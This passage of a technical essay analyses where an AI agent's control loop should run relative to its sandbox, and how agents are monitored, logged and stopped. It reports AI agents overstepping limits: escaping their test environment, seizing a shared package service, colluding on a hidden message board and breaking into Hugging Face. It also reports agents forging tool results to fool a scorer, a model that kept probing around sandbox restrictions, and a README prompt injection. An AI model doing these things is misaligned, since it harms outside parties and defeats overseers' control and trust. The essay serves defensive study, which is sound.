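|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Tool calls, returned text and the conversation | What a command does besides returning text | Commands, if they share the loop's environment; otherwise someone who takes over the harness |
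| In the sandbox's operating system | Programs, files and attempted connections | The instructions behind them | Code that gains enough privilege in the sandbox |
| In an outside proxy | Destinations, and content if it decrypts traffic | Everything that stays off the network | Someone who takes over the proxy |

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a similar case by altering a citation-checking skill so that one of its scripts uploaded the user's private keys before doing the expected work. The agent's own record contained one successful tool call. The system calls showed a program opening a private key and then connecting to an outside host.

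The agent's record and the system record differ greatly even when nothing is wrong. In one run, the agent wrote a short piece of code to look up seven titles in a publication database. The agent's record contained one action, while the system record showed 35 connections to the database.

AgentSpy ran Codex on 77 tasks with three models, three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the benchmark's grading files in 7%. An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have missed both.

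### Checking commands before they run

A monitor in the loop can check a tool call before it runs, which works well if the call has a clear structure. For example, a request to read a file contains the path, which the loop can compare with a rule. A shell command is much harder to check, which is why Claude Code's rules against particular commands are unreliable.

Luzzardi describes this problem at Mendral, where the harness fetches shared notes and skills from a database. The model can bypass this by searching for the notes with a shell command, which runs on the sandbox's own disk. Mendral instructs the model in its prompt not to use the shell for those folders, and the harness parses each command to catch any that mention them. Luzzardi admits that "neither is airtight".

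The consequences at Mendral are mild because the folders don't exist in the sandbox, so the search finds nothing. A security rule that relied on the same parsing would fail more seriously. The parser could miss a path that a command builds at run time, and it would not normally inspect a script that the command starts. In the running example, it would find only the test script's name.

### Monitors in the operating system

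Recording system calls captures much of what the loop misses. AgentSpy also checks each call against fixed rules, such as a ban on opening private keys or contacting hosts outside the task's allowlist. These rules detected four of the five kinds of attack in the experiment and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The result is encouraging, but five kinds of attack are few, and rules about single calls cannot detect whether a program misused a file or host that the task requires.

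AgentSpy's recorder runs outside the agent's program but inside its sandbox, in the same micro-VM as the agent. Bühler and colleagues describe AgentSpy as observing the agent from outside, which is true only of the program. AgentSpy copies the records out when the run ends, so a command that gained root before then could presumably stop the recorder or change the records.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs in the Linux kernel and treats the agent's software as untrusted. The paper explicitly assumes that the attacker has not gained control of the kernel. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that runs as an ordinary user on a well-maintained system, but it would be much weaker for a monitor inside Docker Sandboxes, where the agent can become root.

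Agent-Warden marks an agent's processes and every file they write, then marks any other process that reads one of those files. If a code editor later ran a command from a settings file that the agent had changed, a monitor like this on the editor's computer could connect the command to the agent's change. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden rebuilt such a chain between processes when the application's own record lacked it. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2–3.5%.

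The marks show only that one event may have influenced another, so an investigator would still have to establish what happened. For example, when a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks the process that started it, even if no data passed between them.

AgentSight tries to recover the meaning by joining the two kinds of record. It captures the agent's messages to and from the model where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them, and it records kernel events. It then matches a model's reply to later events by checking which process started which, whether the event followed within a fraction of a second, and whether the same file names, addresses or commands appear in both. A second model reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

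In one test, a project's README sent an agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. This was a single demonstration, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead a model acting as a judge.

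The type of sandbox affects where these monitors can run. A monitor on the host can watch a container's system calls because the container normally shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation, but a monitor on the host can't watch its system calls in the same way because it runs its own kernel.

### The session log as evidence

Claude Managed Agents keeps its session log outside both the harness and the sandbox. The harness adds each event as it happens and can read back any stretch of the log, such as the few events before an action. Events stay in the log even after the harness removes them from the model's conversation to save space, so an investigator can recover instructions that the model no longer has.

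This was a large improvement on the first version of the service, in which the log, harness and sandbox shared one container. Anthropic's engineers could observe a stuck session only through a stream of events sent over the network, and a harness bug, lost packets and an offline container all looked the same. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a user's data. Anthropic writes that this essentially left it unable to debug.

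The separate log survives if the container is lost, so a new harness can resume the session. A hostile command cannot directly delete or rewrite log entries, although it can still put false text in its own output.

Many agents offer much weaker evidence. Most keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends letting only the agent's runtime write to the log and using storage that is append-only or reveals changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

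Append-only storage protects what is already in the log, but it cannot guarantee that the log is complete or true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment from another preprint that tested 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log about itself. The log used a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later edits break the chain. The chain exposed none of the 28, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them. A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded or an entry that was false from the start.

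Managed Agents stores its log outside the harness, but the harness still writes the entries. The log is therefore good evidence of what a hostile command did in the sandbox, but weaker evidence of what a faulty or hijacked harness did, because the harness could leave out events. To check the harness, an operator needs a record from another component. The proxy that calls outside services for the agent could supply one. A call that appeared in the proxy's record but not in the session log would reveal the omission, much as the lie detector revealed a hidden process.

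*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is also a valuable target, because it may contain the full task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens. Anthropic's engineers may no longer need to open a container full of user data, but a log of everything the agent read can hold much of the same data. An operator has to restrict who can read the log as well as who can change it.

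### Claude Cowork and company security software

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files and report suspicious activity. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why this software could not look inside it. Cowork's first design ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, so the security software could detect only a hypervisor process and could not inspect what ran inside.

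Garfinkel and Rosenblum's method could in principle let security software outside the virtual machine see some of what happens inside. But it needs a hypervisor that lets another program inspect the virtual machine, and they had to modify theirs to allow this. The security software would also have to interpret the memory of the Linux system inside. A company could instead run its detector in the virtual machine if Anthropic allowed it, but an agent that gained root there might be able to disable the detector.

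Anthropic instead lets administrators export event logs in a standard format called OTLP. It concedes that retrieving logs after the fact "is not the same as live monitoring".

A company can use the exported logs to investigate a session or keep a record for its auditors, but not to interrupt an upload that has already finished. The logs are also less independent than the company's own detector, because they depend on what Cowork records about itself.

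Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine, which probably let companies monitor more of the agent's activity, although Anthropic gave a different reason for the move. Security software can normally monitor the tools that now run on the host, but it still cannot monitor what a shell command does inside the virtual machine. In Cowork's newer cloud sessions, software on the employee's computer can monitor only what the desktop app does on that computer.

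The same move therefore gave the loop more access to the user's computer and made the company more likely to notice its misuse. A company that relies heavily on live detection might reasonably prefer that arrangement, but one with no security team to respond to alerts would gain little from it.

### Defences built into the harness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence outside the harness suffers from "context blindness". A guard that examines only the next tool call does not have the poisoned text that led to it. In the running example, such a guard could not tell whether an upload came from the developer's request or from the comment in the README.

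SafeHarness therefore builds its checks into the loop. It filters text, including tool results, before the model reads it, and labels each piece with its source and a trust level. When the model requests a tool, the harness first checks whether the agent currently has permission for a tool that risky. Fixed rules then score the request, and a second model reviews unclear cases. If that review is inconclusive, the second model checks whether the user's wishes or an injected instruction led to the call. After a confirmed attack, the harness restores an earlier state and withdraws the riskiest tools.

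The experiment used 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks in which an agent could do harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on them with and without extended reasoning, in three kinds of harness. The experiment tested each combination under five kinds of attack and without an attack. The table gives the results for the simplest harness without extended reasoning.

| Defence | Unsafe behaviour | Successful attacks | Attacked tasks completed safely |
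|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 40.7% | 38.7% | 55.7% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 47.2% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Pattern detection and a model's audit | 46.8% | 44.8% | 49.5% |
| SafeHarness | 28.7% | 26.4% | 67.5% |

Across all six combinations of harness and reasoning mode, SafeHarness lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour by 14 to 24 percentage points compared with no defence. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from placing the checks in the harness, because SafeHarness also had permission limits and a way to restore earlier states, which the other defences lacked. Ordinary safety instructions in the prompt did better than both the filter and the audit, although they needed no access to the harness's internal state.

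In one harness, where a second agent criticised each proposed action, the gain came with fewer meaningful responses. The share of tasks that received one fell from 86.5% to 77.9% in runs without extended reasoning. Agents given only safety instructions completed slightly more attacked tasks safely than agents using SafeHarness, 62.3% against 59.4%.

The grading may have overstated how well SafeHarness works, because GPT-4o-mini both reviewed unclear tool calls for SafeHarness and graded the finished runs. A harmful action that it misjudged as safe could pass both checks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may share blind spots, and they also used some fixed rules as a check.

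The most important limit for the placement of the loop is in the threat model. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker can plant text, alter tool descriptions and forge conversation history, but cannot modify the harness's code. They simulated the tools in the experiment, so no hostile command ran beside the harness. If a real loop shared a sandbox with a shell, a command might be able to switch off all four layers of SafeHarness. They also note that agents that write and run arbitrary code have a much larger attack surface.

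If the control loop runs outside the sandbox, defensive checks built into the harness can use the full conversation, and commands run inside the sandbox can't reach them. But the checks still read hostile text, and they make the harness larger, so a flaw in them could give an attacker a way in.

An operator who runs the loop inside the sandbox can recover much of the context by relaying the loop's model calls through a proxy. Because Codex resends its conversation on each pass, the proxy sees most of what the model receives. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic already routes tool calls through proxies that can inspect results before the model reads them, and it notes that a small, fast model can do this.

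The proxy could also compare each request with earlier ones, and might then detect that a hostile command had rewritten the history. It would have to allow for the harness legitimately shortening the conversation. It wouldn't receive anything the loop never sends to the model, such as whether a person clicked "allow", so a record of approvals that has to survive a hijacked loop must be stored separately, outside the sandbox.

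## How is an agent stopped in each arrangement?

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the operator has to stop the agent. This can take four separate acts:

- **Cut off model calls.** The model's provider, or a proxy in front of it, refuses further requests, so the agent receives no new decisions.
- **Stop the loop.** The operator ends the loop's program or makes it refuse every tool call.
- **Destroy the sandbox.** The operator deletes the container or virtual machine and everything running in it.
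- **Revoke credentials.** The services that issued the agent's keys and tokens stop accepting them.

Suppose the agent with the failing test has followed the hidden comment in the README. By the time the developer notices, the agent has left a process running in the background, scheduled a job for the next morning, obtained a temporary token from the code host and saved the attacker's instructions in its memory. The table shows what remains if the developer takes only one action, assuming the agent's memory is in the same place as its loop.

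| Act alone | Background process | Scheduled job | Issued token | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off model calls, either placement | Keeps running | Still runs, but without the model | Still valid | Remains |
| Stop the loop, loop inside | Keeps running, unless the loop was the container's main program | Still runs, and may restart the loop | Still valid | Remains |
| Stop the loop, loop outside | Keeps running in the sandbox | Still runs; a scheduler outside may start a new loop | Still valid | Remains |
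| Destroy the sandbox, loop inside | Ends | Ends, unless an outside service holds the schedule | Still valid | Disappears, unless the operator keeps a copy elsewhere |
| Destroy the sandbox, loop outside | Ends, but the loop may start another | Ends if it was in the sandbox; the harness's own schedule remains | Still valid | Remains |
| Revoke credentials, either placement | Keeps running with less access | Still runs with less access | Stops working, if the operator knows about it | Remains |

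Revocation is hard because the operator has to find every credential. A service may have exchanged the original key for a temporary token that stays valid until it expires. Changing the database password usually doesn't close open connections, so a process that has already logged in can keep reading records.

The agent may also have created its own access to other systems. In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026, each run had its own container, but many runs shared a server that supplied software packages. On July 5, OpenAI found that an agent had created a permanent account on that server. Deleting the agent's container would not have removed the account. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

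### Stopping a loop inside the sandbox

When the loop and its commands share a sandbox, destroying the sandbox stops both. The host machine can do this from outside the sandbox, so even a hijacked loop cannot prevent it. This is an advantage of both the shared container and the virtual machine that holds the whole agent. Tools that run outside the sandbox, such as the MCP servers that Docker's gateway starts on the developer's laptop, have to be stopped separately.

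Operators usually also want an agent to stop by itself after a set time. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested small models on reproducing known software flaws. They ran the harness inside a container and limited each run to 7,200 seconds, a cap "enforced inside the container", but did not limit the number of steps. They doubled the 3,600 seconds allowed by the benchmark's own harness because the shorter cap cut off too many runs by the slowest models.

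A timer like this is adequate for ending slow runs so that an experiment can continue. It is weaker as a safety limit because, like any limit inside the sandbox, it depends on the sandbox. Even a fault could stop it, for example if the container ran out of memory and the system killed the timer's process.

The experiment's container was also configured with read-only system files, a fixed amount of temporary storage, and no route to the internet. García-Carrasco and colleagues added the storage limits after their smallest model got into a loop and filled the disk in a preliminary run, so even an agent that nobody has attacked can need a firm limit. The container got its model replies from a separate server. A second timer on that server or on the host could have stopped a run even if the first had failed.

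What a limit measures matters as much as where it is enforced. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer set a maximum number of turns, but OpenAI defines a turn as one step by the model, so a single command can run for hours within one turn. A spending cap on the model key also wouldn't stop a background process, because the process doesn't need the model. A time limit on the sandbox would end that process, but a loop outside the sandbox would continue. An operator who runs the loop outside therefore needs both a time limit on the sandbox, enforced by its host, and a spending limit, enforced by the model provider or a proxy.

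### Stopping a loop outside the sandbox

When the loop runs on a server and the commands run in a remote sandbox, the developer has to stop both, because stopping either one can leave the other running.

If the developer ends the loop first, the background process continues in the sandbox. OpenAI's sample code guards against this with a clean-up step that closes or deletes the sandbox even if the agent's run ends in an error. But that step is part of the harness program, so it doesn't run if an operator kills the program outright. The sandbox may then keep running until it reaches the hosting company's time limit.

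When Claude Code or Codex CLI runs on a laptop, there is often no container to delete. A background process can keep running after the loop ends, although it remains under the operating-system limits it inherited. The developer has to find it and end it by hand.

If the developer destroys the sandbox first, the loop may replace it. In Claude Managed Agents, the harness treats a dead container as a failed tool call and reports the error to Claude. If Claude tries again, the service can create a new container from a standard recipe. Anthropic designed it this way so that engineers would not have to repair failed containers. The new container would not contain the background process, but the conversation would still include the hidden comment, so the model may request the same command again.

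This has become more likely as models have become more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access with monitoring of whole runs and more control for users. A loop that only refuses each tool call and reports the refusal to the model has not stopped the agent, because the model may keep trying other approaches.

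Killing the harness in Managed Agents has the same problem, because the service can start a new one that resumes the session from its log. This is useful after a crash, but after a deliberate stop it could bring back the hijacked session, including the attacker's text, unless the recovery system receives a signal that the stop was intentional.

Anthropic also allows one agent to pass a sandbox to another. Stopping the first agent's loop after that would leave the second agent in control of the sandbox.

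With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, the loop runs on Anthropic's servers and the sandbox runs on the customer's machines. The customer can shut down its machines immediately, but the loop could continue to call the model and any tools that don't go through the customer's worker. The session might also return to the queue, where another of the customer's workers could claim it. The customer therefore has to end the session at Anthropic as well.

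### What a stop order has to disable

A stop order has to disable the recovery features before it disables the things they would recover. For a loop outside the sandbox, a safe sequence would be:

1. Mark the session as stopped in the system that schedules and restarts work. From then on, that system must refuse to start a harness, create a sandbox or issue new credentials for the session.
2. Cut off the session's model calls and end its loop. Do the same for any other agents or sessions that it started.
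3. Disconnect the sandbox from the network and, if the host allows it, freeze every process inside.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, including temporary tokens and any accounts the agent created. Close open connections.
5. Copy the sandbox's disk and the logs for investigators, then destroy the sandbox.
6. Before starting another session, delete scheduled jobs and check the saved memory and the repository for changes the agent made.

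If the operator revokes credentials before stopping the harness, a harness that renews its tokens automatically may obtain new ones. Freezing the sandbox before destroying it stops any background process from doing more damage and preserves the evidence of what it did.

If an attacker has already copied a credential, however, the operator should revoke it immediately, while colleagues stop the loop.

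When the loop runs inside the sandbox, stopping the agent takes fewer steps because freezing the sandbox also stops the loop. The operator still has to prevent an automatic restart, because a hosting service that replaces stopped containers would start the agent again, with its memory intact if that memory is on a permanent disk.

If a proxy holds the credentials, as in Docker Sandboxes, the operator can remove them from the proxy without affecting the developer's own access. The operator still has to revoke any credentials that were readable inside the sandbox, such as a database password.

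Karliner recommends in SC Media that, before deploying an agent, companies require evidence that shutdown and credential revocation work, and that they repeat the relevant tests after any important change to its model, tools or permissions. A useful test for these arrangements would be to start a long command, issue the stop order, and check an hour later that no process, sandbox or session has come back.

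### Pausing for a person's approval

An operator may also want to stop an agent temporarily, most often so that a person can approve its next action. The agent then has to continue later without losing its work. OpenAI's Agents SDK saves three kinds of state for this purpose:

| Saved state | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `RunState` | The conversation, the state of the tools, the approvals and the agent's position in the task | Continuing the loop |
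| Session state | The details needed to reconnect to a sandbox | Returning to the same sandbox |
| Snapshot | The files in the workspace | Starting a new sandbox with those files |

`RunState` is on the harness side. If the harness runs on the developer's own server, a command in the sandbox cannot add a false approval to `RunState`.

Suppose the agent has repaired the failing test and asks to upload the fix. The harness requires approval for uploads, so it pauses the run and saves `RunState`. The next morning, the developer reads the changes and approves them. When the run resumes, the SDK uses a live sandbox if the developer's program supplies one. Otherwise it looks for the sandbox session recorded in `RunState`, then for any session state supplied separately. It creates a new sandbox only if it finds none of these.

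Pausing the loop does not necessarily pause the sandbox. If the sandbox keeps running overnight, a background process could change the fix after the developer has read it, and the harness would upload a version nobody approved. To prevent this, the host could freeze the sandbox during the review, or the harness could record a digital fingerprint of the reviewed files and refuse to upload files that don't match it.

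A developer may also want the agent to resume with less access. In the SDK, a manifest lists the files, storage and environment variables for each new workspace. The SDK applies the manifest only when it creates a sandbox, so deleting a database password from it has no effect on a run that resumes in its old sandbox. To cut off the agent's access to the database, the developer has to start a new sandbox or change the password at the database.

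Restoring a snapshot also leaves in place anything the agent wrote to remote storage that the developer has connected to the workspace, because the snapshot does not include that storage.

If the developer has turned on the SDK's memory feature, the SDK summarises the conversation when a sandbox session closes and writes the lessons to memory files. After an attack, these files could include the attacker's instructions, and a snapshot taken afterwards would carry them into the next sandbox. An operator who suspects an attack should therefore discard the files or start again from a snapshot made before the agent opened the README.

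### Automated shutdown at OpenAI

A person may take too long to decide whether to stop an agent. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets out work on stronger monitoring and containment during training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about a fifth.

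OpenAI told members of Congress in a September 2 letter that it was developing systems that could shut down AI activity automatically. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, citing Reuters, describes the procedure at that time. Automated alerts paged researchers and security engineers. After a particularly severe warning, they were to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but an agent could do a lot in that time.

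On November 9, OpenAI announced a faster system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can stop any model workload in the company's research infrastructure, including the agents it trains and evaluates. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works:

1. The code that runs a job requests an ID for the job from Control Room.
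2. The code includes this ID whenever it requests output from a model.
3. The inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the engine returns no output.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache that presumably lets engines reuse a recent permission for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, about fifty times as long, so automating that decision could save much more time than making the stop itself faster.

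OpenAI has apparently begun using a second model to watch the training of every frontier model. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that this second model can order a system called Control Room to stop the model being trained.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports why OpenAI put the check in the inference engine. Many researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so OpenAI considers that code a poor place for a critical safeguard. Inference runs through a smaller number of uniform code paths, which suits Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. To keep jobs from bypassing the check, OpenAI continually looks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider.

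If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. According to The Insider, this rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule prevents an agent from keeping itself running by disabling Control Room, but it also lets a fault in Control Room halt all the research that depends on it.

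Control Room performs only the first of the four acts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that the job's code keeps running after a stop. Presumably, any processes the agent has started also keep running, and its credentials remain valid. The code could also keep requesting output under a new ID if Control Room let it register again. OpenAI requires every job that involves an agent to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe. It could therefore prevent this by blocking the safety case along with the ID.

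The system covers OpenAI's research but not its public products, for which OpenAI has other ways to take down a model. Taking down a model to stop one customer's hijacked agent would affect everyone else who uses that model, so the customer would do better to revoke the agent's model key. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" to companies that run agents, which targets the resources an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

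Control Room's performance figures come only from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

An automatic stop also depends on a monitor noticing the problem. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model since replaced by newer ones. The test ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. If the monitor misses an attack, a switch that works in 35 seconds is no better than one that takes an hour. Limits on time and spending don't depend on the monitor, so they still apply when it fails.

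The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of particularly powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to suspend or shut them down after certain incidents, according to Digital Trends. If a law required only the ability to switch off a model, a developer could comply while an agent's processes, accounts and tokens remained active on other companies' computers.

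## Which failures does moving the loop not prevent?

Commands run in a sandbox whether the loop is next to them or on another machine. They usually need software packages, files and some network access, and a failure in any of these can do serious harm in either arrangement. OpenAI had such a failure in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

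### How OpenAI isolated its agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an environment with three main parts:

- Each run had its own container, where the agent could use a shell and other tools.
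- A network boundary limited the containers' outgoing connections. OpenAI controlled it separately from the containers, and its strictness varied with the work.
- A package service, OpenAI's own installation of a commercial program called Artifactory, supplied software so that the containers did not have to contact public sites. Many runs shared this service and a single credential for it.

Every agent could reach the package service, which could fetch files from the internet and stored things that other agents could find. The service therefore linked containers that were meant to be separate from each other and from the internet. Agents began misusing it two months before the attack.

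| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in the package service. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service. |
| June 27 | A security tool reports suspicious activity in the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
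| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable. OpenAI investigates, finds the takeover and shuts the service down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations with a rebuilt service. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
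| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, blocks new ExploitGym runs and cuts the containers' network access. |

### Alerts that did not stop the run

The monitoring worked on June 27. The responders identified the right evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. The failure was the decision to let the run continue, which OpenAI does not explain. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The relevant control was a rule specifying which alerts end a run and who must be told about them.

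OpenAI would have had to shut down the package service as well as stop that one run, because agents had taken control of the service the day before. It did shut down the service on July 5.

Before resuming work, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests agents could make. Rebuilding the service also erased the old messages. But many runs still shared the rebuilt service, and agents regained internet access within a day.

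Deleting the messages could not undo what the model had learned in training. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them more likely to do it again. Replacing the package service or moving the loop would not remove that habit either.

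The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert on July 19, and about five and a half more hours passed before the first attempts to stop the runs. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) calls the monitoring inadequate because OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

### How a shared service joins separate sandboxes

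METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all of which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were on the message board. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and two of its researchers worked on the investigation with one from Redwood Research for six days at OpenAI's offices.

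An agent in one container can influence an agent in another, even without a direct connection between the containers, if it can change something in a service and the other agent can see the change. Stronger isolation around each container doesn't prevent this, because the operator deliberately allowed both agents to access the service.

Agents can pass messages through a service that seems to be only for downloads. Many package services save a copy of whatever someone requests, so each download can change what the next user finds. METR reports that agents first noticed each other through traces of ordinary package downloads. The agents needed no more permission to post messages than to install a package.

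Once a service connects the sandboxes, the rule about shared permissions applies to the whole group of agents. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board, where every other agent could use them. The agents also pooled their time. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. Some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to run an experiment for the others. A limit on each run therefore did not limit what the group could do.

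The service also remained after the runs ended. On July 19, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. Deleting the earlier containers could not have prevented this.

The same thing could happen to a company that runs hundreds of coding agents with a shared package cache. If the poisoned README hijacks one agent, that agent could leave instructions in the cache for agents working on other projects. Each agent's loop would pass the text to its model as an ordinary result, whether the loop ran inside or outside the sandbox.

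To prevent this, an operator can give each run its own package service, or a fixed collection of packages that no request can change. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated part of the incident offline and found that agents started coordinating after one line of configuration listed a shared message board. The experiment could not reproduce the escape from the sandbox, so it supports only the point about communication. The paper recommends keeping shared services out of sandboxes, because a rule against using them failed.

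OpenAI's package service was a confused deputy as well. On July 9, the network boundary correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then reached it through the package service, which had the access that the container lacked. To keep a sandbox offline, an operator has to check every service the sandbox can reach, and every service that those services can reach in turn.

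### Where OpenAI's loop ran

OpenAI does not say in its report where the agents' loop ran, but METR provides some indirect evidence consistent with a loop outside the sandbox. Some agents edited log files in their containers without affecting the transcripts METR read, which a different mechanism recorded. A program in the virtual machine around each container received the tool calls and carried them out, which suggests that the calls came from somewhere else.

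However, when a container reset, the agent's memory and the recent part of its transcript also went back to an earlier point. The conversation was therefore tied to the container in some way, though an outside harness could have restored both together.

The package service, the containers and the response to alerts all failed in this incident, and the agents' commands would have depended on all three wherever the loop ran. A loop in the same virtual machine would have been another target, because two agents independently gained root there on July 9. The incident cannot show that an outside loop failed, or how much worse an inside loop would have been.

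### When the sandbox returns false results

Some agents used their control of the virtual machine to replace the program that carried out tool calls, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of false results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All of these were small tests, such as a command that returned the wrong word. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating.

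OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false results. Both could be right if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the system stored it. METR found no successful change of that kind either, although its researchers relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts and may have missed some.

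Even a log kept outside the sandbox cannot guarantee that the sandbox ran the command it was given. To check this, an operator needs a recorder on the host, beneath the virtual machine, or must rerun important commands in a clean sandbox. A monitor that reads the whole transcript may also help, because the agents had to set up the deception with commands that the transcript recorded correctly.

The transcripts were also incomplete, partly because of the container resets. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A log that isn't reset with the sandbox would avoid the losses caused by resets.

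OpenAI warns that groups of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise well-configured environment, so a loop outside the sandbox still depends on the sandbox being secure. On July 19, agents used an already public flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container that ran the package service, then gained control of the group of machines around it. The relevant safeguard was updating the kernel on those machines promptly.

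### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies match the parts that failed.

| What failed | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| The shared package service | OpenAI first blocked the research containers' access to it, then removed it from their environment. |
| The network boundary, which did not account for indirect routes | Two independent sets of controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, now have to cover indirect routes to the internet as well. |
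| The isolation of commands from the machine beneath | High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. |
| The monitoring of agents' behaviour | OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with the aim of covering all work in which a model has tools. |
| The response to alerts | OpenAI is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run. |

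None of these changes concerns where the loop runs. That may be because it already ran outside the sandbox, so the list is not evidence that placement is unimportant.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often stated their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so those methods may work less well on an attack that looks different. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

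The instructions a harness gives the model can matter more than where the harness runs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task. With the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's Codex product, the rate could be less than 1% of the rate with a simple research prompt. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so even at a very low rate, some could still attempt such attacks.

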